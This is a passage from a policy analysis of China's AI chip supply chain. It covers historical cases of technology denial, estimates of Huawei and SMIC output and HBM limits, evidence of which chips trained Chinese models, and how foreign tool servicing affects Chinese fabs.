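However, Dongarra (2026) notes in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* that nobody has stated who made the processor or by what process. The processor uses an instruction set from Arm, a British company, so the design is not purely Chinese. In November 2026, TOP500 (2026) reported no other large new Chinese machine. Choosing to show one impressive computer is still a long way from declaring all of a country's data centres.

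### Building one machine and supplying an industry

A country can build a record-breaking supercomputer with relatively few chips. TaihuLight used 40,960 processors. LineShine has 13.8 million cores at 304 per processor, or about 45,000 processors. By comparison, China reportedly imported about a million Nvidia chips in 2024.

A state laboratory can also afford things that a cloud company can't, such as a low yield (the share of chips that work), special software for one machine and a large electricity bill. LineShine does 52 billion operations per second for each watt, compared with 61 billion for El Capitan, the American machine it displaced.

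LineShine's designers meant it for AI as well as science, but it is much less impressive at AI because it has no separate accelerators for low-precision arithmetic. Its LX2 processor uses 690 watts, about as much as an H100, but does only a quarter as many 16-bit operations. The whole machine's 16-bit speed, expressed in H100s, is roughly:

45,360 processors × 241 trillion operations per second ÷ 990 trillion ≈ 11,000 H100s

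On a test closer to AI work, LineShine came fourth, with less than half of El Capitan's score. Goodrich said LineShine would not make the top five if the large cloud companies submitted their own machines. Leading the TOP500 is therefore poor evidence that China can supply an AI industry, just as Huawei's much-publicized 2023 phone chip was little evidence of production volume.

### Two atomic bombs

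British, Canadian and American scientists built the first atomic bombs together during the Second World War. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information even with allies. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, according to the UK government's *The History of the UK's Nuclear Weapons Programme*. Leonard Owen, an engineer in the programme, later said the Act was probably one of the best things that happened because it "made us work and think for ourselves", according to UK Defence Journal.

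The American refusal was not the only reason Britain built its own bomb, although Owen's remark is what critics of denial would expect. British ministers also feared that the United States would withdraw from Europe and that Britain would lose its standing as a great power. Prime Minister Clement Attlee was convinced that the bomb had changed warfare, according to the UK Government's *What's the context* (2022). He might well have wanted a British bomb even if Congress had been willing to share more.

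China built its bomb after a more abrupt refusal. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised to give China a prototype bomb and its technical data. It withdrew the offer in June 1959 and called its advisers home the next year. Chinese scientists code-named the project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

Both countries had a head start, because British scientists had worked on the American project and Soviet engineers had helped plan Chinese nuclear plants before they left. Their goal also stayed fixed. A simple atomic bomb can deter an enemy even after another country builds a better one, whereas a chip that was excellent in 2020 may be too slow to sell in 2026.

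Britain found it harder to produce bombs in quantity than to test one. It had only ten in 1955 and fourteen in 1956, and for a time it relied on American bombs to arm some of its aircraft. It had also fallen behind again in November 1952, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb within a month of Britain's first successful test.

The aftermath depended more on politics than technology. Britain tested a working hydrogen bomb design in November 1957, and the following July Britain and the United States signed an agreement to share nuclear information again. In 1963 Britain agreed to buy American Polaris missiles. It had proved it could build the weapons alone, but chose to depend on an ally that had better ones. Moscow's relationship with China did not recover in this way. When Moscow signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in 1963, China denounced the treaty and went on to test nuclear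 weapons.

### When another supplier will sell

In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites back under its munitions rules, after inquiries into whether American companies had helped China improve its rockets. European manufacturers already knew how to build satellites, and one of them, Alcatel, designed a model without the controlled American parts. In 2005 a Chinese rocket launched one for an operator in Hong Kong. Congress loosened the rules in 2013, though not for China. The controls sent business to a European competitor without making China much more independent, because the customer changed suppliers.

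China's space station also owes something to Russia, which sold Beijing spacecraft technology in the 1990s. Beijing had approved a crewed space programme in 1992, with a station as its final stage. In 2011, a US law stopped NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with China without special approval. The law may have strengthened China's commitment to the station, which it completed in 2022, but it did not start the project.

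India had fewer alternatives. In 1991 its space agency, ISRO, arranged to buy Russian cryogenic engines, which burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, together with the know-how to make them. Washington objected that the technology could help India build missiles, and in 1992 it imposed sanctions on both the buyer and the seller. In 1993 Russia agreed to supply finished engines but not the know-how. Few other countries could make such engines, and they were unlikely to defy Washington for a single customer.

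India's first flight with its own engine failed in 2010, and the next succeeded in January 2014. That was a very long delay for a technology the Soviet Union had developed in the 1960s. Russian engines kept India's rocket flying in the meantime, which may have made a domestic one less urgent. A modest budget and the difficulty of the work would also explain much of the delay.

Washington lost little influence when India eventually succeeded. India joined the international group that restricts missile exports in 2016, and in 2025 a rocket with an Indian cryogenic engine launched a radar satellite that NASA and ISRO built together. As with Britain, better relations mattered more than whether the technology was still scarce.

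### Selling jet engines while withholding the know-how

Western companies sell China finished airliner engines but do not share the methods for making the hottest parts, such as turbine blades grown from a single crystal of metal. After the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the United States and Europe also stopped selling China arms, but Russia later supplied it with fighter engines. China began work on a modern fighter engine, the WS-10, in the 1980s but did not use it widely until about 2010. Its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM, a joint venture between American and French companies.

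The C919 airliner shows that supplying a finished product can give a country lasting leverage. By 2025 China had spent decades and a great deal of money on developing engines, but the aircraft still needed foreign ones. That year, during the dispute over rare earths, Washington suspended some exports to the aircraft's maker, then allowed them again a few weeks later.

The WS-10 took more than twenty years even though it had a guaranteed customer in the Chinese air force, so most of the delay must have come from the difficulty of the technology. An engine has to run for thousands of hours without failing, and taking one apart does not show how its makers achieved that. Sales of foreign engines may also have helped to preserve China's dependence, because an airline that can buy a proven foreign engine has little reason to try a new domestic one. Someone who wants to sell AI chips while restricting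 chipmaking tools could take encouragement from this history.

AI chips resemble jet engines in that customers need them in large numbers, the best ones keep improving, and only a few companies can supply the critical equipment. If the comparison holds, China would probably need much longer to compete with Nvidia than Britain needed to test an atomic bomb.

The comparison changes if the purpose is safety, because a fixed limit on training runs does not move over time, just as the requirements for a bomb did not. LineShine is equivalent to 11,000 H100s, which is already at the lower end of Barnett's range for training a leading model. It would be slow and awkward to use for this, but it suggests that a state could cross such a limit long before its companies were competitive.

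### The denials that left no record

These seven cases are a biased sample because failed denials are better remembered than successful ones. When a country builds a bomb or a supercomputer after others refused to help, it celebrates and its engineers write memoirs. When a denial works, a company quietly cancels a project or never starts it, which leaves historians little to write about.

Suppose governments made 20 serious denials, and five led to an independent product within ten years. All five successes become well known, but only three of the 15 failures do. Someone who studies only the well-known cases will find that denial led to independence in five of eight, or 63%, when the true rate is 25%.

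In the 1970s, American pressure helped stop France from selling South Korea a plant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and South Korea gave up its nuclear weapons programme. Taiwan closed its own programme in 1988, also under American pressure. Both relied on the United States for protection, so Washington could threaten them with much more than the loss of equipment. It has no comparable hold over China. The memory maker Fujian Jinhua is a rare visible example of a Chinese chip company that halted production because of an American ban.

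Governments also choose whom to deny technology, and they worry most about countries already close to success. NUDT had built the world's fastest supercomputer before the United States cut off its supply of Intel processors. Its quick recovery is therefore better evidence of how capable, well-funded organisations respond to a ban than of a ban's usual effect.

The opposite mistake is to credit denial with every product a country failed to make, because some projects would have failed anyway and others would never have found a customer. Unfinished efforts are also hard to classify. India's attempt to build a cryogenic engine, for example, would have counted as a success for denial in 2009 but no longer by 2014.

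A fairer test would start with a complete list of refused export licences and follow what each buyer did over the next twenty years. American law keeps most licence applications confidential, so outside researchers can't draw up such a list.

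## How much of the AI chip supply chain China can now run alone

In August 2023, while the American commerce secretary was visiting China, Huawei released a phone called the Mate 60 Pro. It ran on a 7-nanometre processor that Huawei had designed and SMIC had made, although Washington had meant its controls to stop both companies at 10 nanometres. Chinese state media called the phone proof that sanctions had failed, but according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, SMIC had clearly used American machines and materials, Huawei had most likely designed the chip with pirated American software, and the phone's memory came from SK Hynix in South Korea.

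The phone showed that China could make some advanced chips, but not that it could make enough for its own needs or make them without foreign tools. A small supply is enough for a supercomputer or a military project, while a supply that met all Chinese demand would leave companies little reason to buy from Nvidia or rent American chips abroad. To escape foreign chokepoints, the industry would have to make chips without foreign tools. In late 2026 China was making hundreds of thousands of AI chips a year, well short of demand, and was making them largely on imported machines.

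| Layer | Leading Chinese suppliers | What China still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba | Design software |
| Fabrication | SMIC; Huawei is adding its own fabs | Most advanced chipmaking tools |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT | Finished memory, from stockpiles or smugglers |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu | Some stacking and bonding tools |
| Lithography | SMEE | Immersion machines; EUV is unavailable |
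| Other chipmaking tools | Naura, AMEC, SiCarrier | Many types of tool, and parts for them |
| Materials | Various smaller firms | The most advanced light-sensitive chemicals, mainly Japanese |
| Design software | Empyrean, Huawei | American software for advanced chips |
| Programming software | Huawei (CANN) | Nvidia's CUDA, for most training |

### Huawei's chips and the plants that make them

China needs the least outside help with chip design. CSIS judged the design of Huawei's 2023 phone chip to be at least as good as the best Western designs of the 7-nanometre era. Huawei also dominates the Chinese AI chip market. In May 2026, Morgan Stanley expected it to take a 62% share that year and Cambricon 14%, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs*.

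Huawei's main AI chip in 2025 was the Ascend 910C. Its successor, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions: the 950PR, mainly for inference, and the 950DT, which has faster memory and is also meant for training. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported in May 2026 that Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of the 950PR that year and expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion.

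Customers wanted more chips than Huawei could make. The price of the 950PR had risen by about 20% by May, and Huawei later raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming a shortage of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which is more than a fifth of the number of 950PRs that Huawei hoped to make in 2026.

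At its annual conference in September, Huawei admitted that it could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It also announced that its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. The inference version should follow in the third quarter. Huawei expects the 960 series to be about twice as fast as the 950, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows*). These are Huawei's promises about its own products, and an early launch date is not evidence of how many chips it will be able to ship.

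Shipments depend mainly on SMIC, which makes the 950PR on a process it calls N+3. A teardown of a newer Huawei phone chip made on N+3 found that SMIC packs transistors more densely than before, but that the process is still in the 7-nanometre class and far behind foreign rivals in energy efficiency (Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). In the three years after the Mate 60 Pro, SMIC had improved its 7-nanometre process but had not clearly moved beyond it.

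SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips. A production line that SMIC opened in mid-2026 would therefore deliver no finished Ascends until 2027.

SMIC was the only Chinese foundry with a 7-nanometre-class process in August 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Huawei is adding two plants, although their formal ownership is unclear. Once complete, they could make more than SMIC's comparable lines do now.

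### Memory and packaging

Of the parts of the supply chain that go into a finished chip, China is weakest in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, is very good at ordinary memory and ranks fourth in the world by revenue. HBM is harder because it requires stacking several memory chips, drilling vertical connections through them and discarding the whole stack if one chip fails.

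In October 2026 CXMT was preparing limited production of HBM3E, the generation of memory used in Nvidia's H200. Only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report in The Standard that cites two unnamed people. One of them said the memory performed more like the previous generation. Chinese chipmakers were also buying foreign HBM through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the normal price.

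Huawei says it has designed its own HBM for the Ascend 950 but does not say who makes it. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, published by Tom's Hardware in November, found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. If that is right, Huawei must be relying on small domestic batches, foreign memory chips that someone stacks for it, or old stock, and nobody outside the company seems to know which.

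Packaging looks less troublesome. JCET and Tongfu, two Chinese packaging companies, are building capacity to drill and stack CXMT's memory chips. The best bonding machines for this work are under export controls, but older machines can do it more slowly, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Huawei also relies on packaging and networking to make up for weak individual chips, but this uses more electricity. Its CloudMatrix 384 system draws nearly four times as much power as the Nvidia system it competes with.

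### From wafers to computing power

To estimate how much AI compute China can make, one has to work out how many chips its fabs could supply and how many its memory could supply, then take the smaller number:

Chips the fabs allow = wafers a year × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

Chips the memory allows = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip

The 910C is a good example because more is known about it than about the 950. Suppose that its dies, the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, are about 650 square millimetres each, so that about 80 fit on a wafer, and that 40% of them work. The 40% is a guess, because neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes a yield.

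1. **Wafers.** Patel and colleagues thought in September 2025 that Ascend production would need at most 20,000 SMIC wafers a month, or 240,000 a year.
2. **Dies.** At 80 per wafer, that makes 19.2 million dies a year.
3. **Yield.** If 40% work, Huawei gets 7.68 million good dies.
4. **Chips.** Each 910C contains two dies, so the fabs could supply 3.84 million chips, ignoring any that fail in packaging.
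5. **Memory.** Each 910C needs eight HBM stacks. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips.
6. **Performance.** On paper, a 910C has about 80% of an H100's computing speed, so 250,000 of them equal about 200,000 H100s. DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed only 60% as well in practice, which would reduce this to 150,000.

In this example, there is enough memory for only one in fifteen of the chips the fabs could supply. Patel and colleagues meant this when they said SMIC would have ample capacity. They forecast that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited memory, but only 250,000 to 300,000 with CXMT's memory.

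According to the same report, Huawei did better before 2026 because TSMC had made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for it, in violation of American export controls, and China had bought about 13 million foreign HBM stacks. Samsung sent 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 controls. Most of the Ascends Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what China can make alone.

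The wafer figures deserve some doubt. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and called that conservative. Tom's Hardware, however, reported that SMIC wanted a fivefold increase to 100,000 over two years, which implies that it started with about 20,000. Huawei would have to share those wafers with its own phone chips and with other companies. The answer is also very sensitive to yield:

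| Wafers a month for Ascend | Yield | 910Cs a year that the fabs allow |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 40% | 3,840,000 |
| 5,000 | 40% | 960,000 |
| 5,000 | 20% | 480,000 |

Even the lowest figure exceeds what 2 million HBM stacks would allow. But if Huawei obtained more memory, SMIC's production capacity could quickly become the limit.

### Why ample wafers can still mean 2% of Nvidia

In December 2025, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), compared Huawei's total output with Nvidia's by multiplying the number of chips each company would make by the chips' TPP. Even on deliberately generous assumptions, Huawei would make about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. On McGuire's middle assumptions, which halve Huawei's output, the figure starts below 3% and falls to 1% by 2027.

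His 2025 figure is easy to check roughly. He assumed that Huawei made 800,000 910Cs and Nvidia made 4.5 million chips, of which 80% were Blackwell and the rest were the older Hopper. Nvidia's best chip was worth about five 910Cs, and a Hopper chip about 1.25:

Nvidia: (3.6 million × 5) + (0.9 million × 1.25) ≈ 19.1 million 910Cs

Huawei's share: 0.8 million ÷ 19.1 million ≈ 4%

The result is slightly below McGuire's because the calculation counts every Blackwell chip as the best one. For 2027 he assumed 4 million Ascend 950s and about 10 million Nvidia chips. Huawei would make almost 40% as many chips as Nvidia, but Nvidia's best would be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's, so Huawei's total computing power would be a little over 2% of Nvidia's.

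The two estimates are therefore compatible. Patel and colleagues asked whether SMIC could supply enough silicon for millions of Ascends, while McGuire compared the total computing power of those Ascends with that of an American competitor that was growing quickly and had TSMC's best processes. Huawei could fall further behind that competitor even if it doubled its output every year.

They also agree more closely about 2025 than McGuire suggests. He describes 800,000 chips as twice the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had put Huawei's shipments that year at 805,000, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. He attributes to SemiAnalysis a 2025 figure of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, which is close to what it forecast for 2026. His generous case for 2025 was therefore close to SemiAnalysis's ordinary estimate, which makes 5% more plausible for that year than his wording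 implies.

McGuire wanted to show that competition from Huawei did not justify selling China the H200, and Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's is the right measure for that. The percentage is less useful for judging whether China has enough chips to train a dangerous model, which depends on the absolute number.

### How the forecasts turned out

Several of these forecasts can now be checked against a year or so of events, and the forecast of ample wafers has been the least accurate. By July 2026, fifteen Chinese AI chip companies were competing for SMIC's 7-nanometre-class capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, called this capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. SMIC as a whole ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter (The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*), though that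 figure includes its many lines for older chips. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the industry expected a severe capacity crunch in 2027 that would last until at least mid-2028 (Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

| Forecast | Made by | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC stops limiting Ascend output by the end of 2025 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Apparently wrong: designers were competing for its lines in July |
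| CXMT makes about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Probably too high: no volume production by November |
| CXMT can probably make HBM3E in 2026 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Roughly right, in small amounts and with poor yields |
| Huawei has no chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027 | McGuire, December 2025 | Not yet tested: Huawei now promises the Ascend 960DT in early 2027 |
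| Huawei makes fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027 | McGuire, December 2025 | On course: Huawei claimed just over 1,000 in September |
| Huawei makes about 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026 | Huawei's reported target, May 2026 | No published count |

City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* reported the claim of 1,000 systems from Huawei's September conference. If each has 384 processors, Huawei has installed at least 384,000 910Cs. Revenue gives another rough check. Sales of $12 billion on 750,000 chips would average $16,000 each. At that price, the $7.5 billion Huawei earned in 2025 would represent about 470,000 chips, which is closer to McGuire's middle case of 400,000 than to SemiAnalysis's 805,000. This is only weak evidence, because Huawei sells several chips at different prices, as well as complete systems.

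If Huawei comes close to 750,000 950PRs, the memory forecast will have been too pessimistic about Huawei, even though it was too optimistic about CXMT. The most likely reason is that the 950PR uses simpler memory than the 910C, with a bandwidth of up to 1.6 terabytes a second, about a third of the H200's. Foreign memory may also have kept arriving through smuggling, which Patel and colleagues assumed would not happen.

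More Ascend chips would not necessarily mean much more compute, because by McGuire's reading of Huawei's specifications, both versions of the 950 have a lower total processing performance (TPP) than the 910C. By that measure, 750,000 of them would provide less compute than 600,000 H100s. The H100 and H200 have the same computing speed and differ mainly in memory, where the 950PR is well behind both, so it is unclear how the 950PR could rank between them in performance, as Tom's Hardware says it does.

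Market share can also mislead, because it measures what Chinese buyers can get rather than what they need. The research firm TrendForce expected foreign suppliers to provide 21% of China's AI servers in 2026, down from 34% the year before (Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). If Beijing blocked all foreign AI chips, the Chinese share would rise to 100%, but the shortage would get worse.

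### What Chinese developers train on

Leading Chinese developers still seem to train their large models mostly on Nvidia chips and then run them on both Nvidia and domestic chips. The Straits Times described this pattern at DeepSeek and other leading laboratories in September 2026. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* supports a similar conclusion, based on the skills companies were hiring for. Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training, the long first stage in which a large model learns from vast amounts of text.

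Most of the rest of the evidence comes from what developers choose to disclose. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, a survey by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, found no public sign of the training hardware in more than 40% of cases. Nvidia dominated among developers who did disclose their hardware, although Chinese developers were increasingly also using Huawei's Ascend chips. A Chinese company that trained on chips it was not supposed to have would presumably not disclose its hardware.

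In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published a way to get evidence from a model about which chip its developer used. Before training starts, the developer fills the model with random numbers. The software splits this work among the chip's processing units, so the arrangement of the numbers depends on the number of units. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132, while its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Some of the starting numbers barely change during training, and DePue's group, UnemploymentLabs, searched for the combination of chip and random seed that would reproduce them.

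The group found Blackwell patterns in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April. A Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of numbers tested for one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 445 exactly, while an H100 could not reproduce them, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. The newest models tested from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and two other companies had Hopper patterns.

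This is strong evidence about the chip that generated the starting numbers and weaker evidence about the rest of the training. A developer could create the numbers on one machine and train on another, though there is little obvious reason to. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* quotes the researchers as saying their result "supports, without proving" that Blackwell chips did the training. The researchers also can't tell where the chips were. Soha notes that no outside group has yet fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

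The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* had also reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of obtaining Blackwell servers and using more in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. Neither The Information nor Kratsios published technical evidence.

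DeepSeek's experience shows how far Chinese programming software has come and where it still falls short. The company spent months rewriting its code for CANN, Huawei's alternative to CUDA, and had its V4 models running on Huawei's Ascend chips on the day of release. Yet V4 is among the models with patterns associated with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Running a finished model on a new chip is easier than training one, because a training run can require thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and a software fault can ruin it. In 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that an attempt to use Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model.

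Z.ai says it trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips, and the delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on clusters of specialised AI chips it developed itself. If these claims are accurate, Chinese companies can already train some models without Nvidia, and habit and a shortage of domestic chips explain part of their preference for Nvidia. Huawei's Ascend 950DT and 960DT will be a better test because the company intends them for training.

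### Making chips without foreign tools

China is furthest from independence in chipmaking equipment. In 2023, industry experts told CSIS that all Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment that a 7-nanometre fab needs. Chinese toolmakers have improved since then, as their rising share of the home market reflects. But market share measures total sales, and a fab that lacks an inspection machine cannot make up for it by buying more etching machines.

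Huawei has tried to fill the gaps itself. It backs SiCarrier, a toolmaker that copies foreign machines and had raised $2.8 billion by September 2025. Huawei's network of fabs still spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Patel and colleagues thought that more than $30 billion of equipment imported into China might have been available to divert to fabs like these.

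SMEE, the leading Chinese maker of lithography machines, says its dry machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on Chinese production lines and are in working order over 92% of the time. Global Times reported these figures from the company, so they need independent confirmation. Dry machines can't print the finest layers of a 7-nanometre chip. For those, SMIC needs immersion machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to focus the light more sharply. SMEE's dry machines could still print the coarser layers, leaving imported immersion machines free for the difficult ones.

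Immersion machines can make 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC was mass-producing such chips without EUV by 2018. However, the fab has to print each fine layer in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips. EUV machines would need fewer passes. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that China could still import one capable ASML model, the NXT:1980, even for some SMIC plants. SMIC can probably keep improving without EUV, but it will need increasing amounts of time and wafers to do so. The lack of EUV is one reason its yields and speed lag behind TSMC's.

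China may also depend on foreign fabs for some Huawei-branded chips. Patel and colleagues believed in 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to have TSMC make its network switches and data-centre processors. If so, even a system built with SMIC-made Ascends contained Taiwanese parts, and losing those parts would have forced Huawei to use scarce SMIC wafers for switches.

In 2023, all design software for 7-nanometre chips was American. Huawei had announced its own tools for 14-nanometre design that March, but CSIS doubted that it could have finished a 7-nanometre version in time for the phone. American suppliers were barred from renewing Huawei's software licences in 2020, but this has evidently not stopped the company from releasing new chips. Unlike an imported lithography machine, which eventually needs parts and service, a pirated program keeps working without its maker's help.

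## Servicing, spare parts and software for foreign tools in Chinese fabs

A lithography machine in a Chinese fab needs to have its worn parts replaced, its alignment corrected and its faults repaired. ASML does much of this work on the immersion machines it has sold to China. The Dutch government could order ASML to stop, so it still has some power over machines that left the Netherlands years ago. The US government has much less power over exported Nvidia chips, which can run for years without servicing.

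### A year of maintenance

According to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a common model of ASML immersion lithography machine, or scanner, can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or about 2.4 million a year if it never stops. Each wafer goes through many times, once for each pattern, so these are passes rather than finished wafers. The fab loses about 6,600 passes for each day the scanner is down.

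Chipmakers pay for constant help to avoid such losses. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of etching and deposition tools, station full-time staff at customers' fabs to calibrate machines and swap parts. ASML stores spare parts close to its customers and claims to meet more than 99% of requests within 24 hours. Scanners also need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often does on site.

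A deep-ultraviolet lithography scanner gets its light from an excimer laser, which wears out. Replacements usually come from Cymer, a Californian company owned by the Dutch scanner maker ASML, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. The American, Dutch and Japanese governments therefore all have some authority over whether a scanner keeps working.

Calibration matters most for advanced chips, because SMIC makes their fine layers in repeated passes, and each pass has to line up with the ones before it. The alignment error is called overlay. *Lithography* (2024), by a lithography veteran who writes as Graphien, explains that many of ASML's improvements in overlay came from software, such as a new correction algorithm or a way to take more measurements. A fab that loses software support can keep running its current version but gets no further improvements.

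### How quickly output would fall

Published estimates of how long the tools would keep working without support differ widely. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect all the affected tools to be inoperable within a year. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that yields would start to fall after 12 to 18 months, but gives no source. Graphien thought immersion scanners could often run for months without maintenance and for much longer before they needed a spare part. None of these estimates includes data from a scanner that went without support. They may also refer to different machines, since etching tools need new parts more often than scanners because plasma wears away their insides.

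The most likely sequence for a scanner, judging by how each kind of support works, is this:

| What the fab loses | First weeks | Within a year or so | After several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's engineers | Repairs take longer | Local engineers take over, with more mistakes and stoppages | Local engineers become competent, or difficult faults accumulate |
| Calibration and software support | Little change | Overlay worsens, and yields of the finest chips fall first | The fab moves the scanner to coarser layers |
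| Spare parts and lasers | The fab uses its stock | Some parts run out, and the fab strips idle machines | The scanner stops unless Chinese parts work |

Losses in scanner time and yield multiply. If a fab's scanners run for 20% fewer hours and its yield falls from 40% to 30%, its output of working chips falls to 60% of the old level (0.8 × 0.75).

China has hundreds of scanners, so it can also choose which chips to protect. The highest estimate of SMIC's Ascend production in the previous section was 240,000 wafers a year. At a generous 120 passes per wafer, that comes to about 29 million passes, which would take 12 scanners running at their theoretical limit or 24 at half of it. China's 343 immersion scanners belong to different companies and not all are suitable, but Beijing could reserve the best for AI chips and strip others for parts. A servicing ban might therefore seriously damage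 Chinese production of chips for cars and phones before it stopped production of AI processors.

### Fujian Jinhua and the October 2022 rule

Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company, was preparing to make memory chips when the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in October 2018. The department argued that the new plant threatened American companies that supplied memory for military systems. Engineers from American toolmakers left within days, and UMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker developing the manufacturing process, suspended its work. Within months the project had almost stopped. Prosecutors also accused Jinhua of stealing trade secrets from Micron, but a federal judge acquitted it in 2024.

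Jinhua had little chance of recovering on its own, because it was still getting its production line to work and had lost the partner that knew how. Its collapse shows how much power toolmakers have over a new plant, but it is weaker evidence of their power over an established fab, whose own engineers have run the same machines for years.

The October 2022 American export controls disrupted servicing at established Chinese fabs. They required "US persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies, wherever they were) to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, which for processors meant roughly the 16-nanometre generation or beyond. The rule covered servicing even if the tool itself was outside American export law. American toolmakers withdrew staff from YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese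 customers. BIS later exempted Americans who worked for companies based in allied countries.

SMIC and YMTC have both kept operating even though three American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, still can't service tools in advanced Chinese fabs. SMIC has improved its 7-nanometre process since 2022, and IO+ reports that YMTC has stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. This makes it hard to believe that every tool would fail within a year without its maker's servicing, at least outside lithography. But the test was incomplete, because ASML and Tokyo Electron went on servicing their own machines, and American parts may have reached SMIC through other fabs, as whole tools did.

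### What allied governments allow

The US government has tried for years to close the gap between its own servicing rules and those of its allies. In April 2024, Fortune reported that the Biden administration was pressing the Netherlands to stop companies servicing sensitive machines they had sold before Dutch controls took effect that January. ASML's then chief executive, Peter Wennink, told Reuters that the company could service a limited number of restricted systems "but not with U.S. content" (Tom's Hardware, *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*).

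Later that year Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government intended to let licences for some scanner parts expire. Graphien pointed out that Dutch licences covered physical goods, not technical services, so engineers could have kept working even if the parts stopped arriving. In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring licences to export older immersion models, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*.

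ChinaTalk found that, as of June 2026, the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies service equipment in Chinese fabs, including equipment those companies could no longer sell there. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML may carry out basic maintenance but not upgrades that would substantially improve a machine. Japan has controlled exports of 23 categories of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, according to TrendForce.

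American rules also cover some software. In December 2024 BIS restricted licences for programs that could unlock DUV machines for the repeated passes that advanced chips need. The American Enterprise Institute calls this a meaningful speed bump, but reports that Chinese engineers have kept developing their own methods for making 7-nanometre chips on older scanners.

### The MATCH Act

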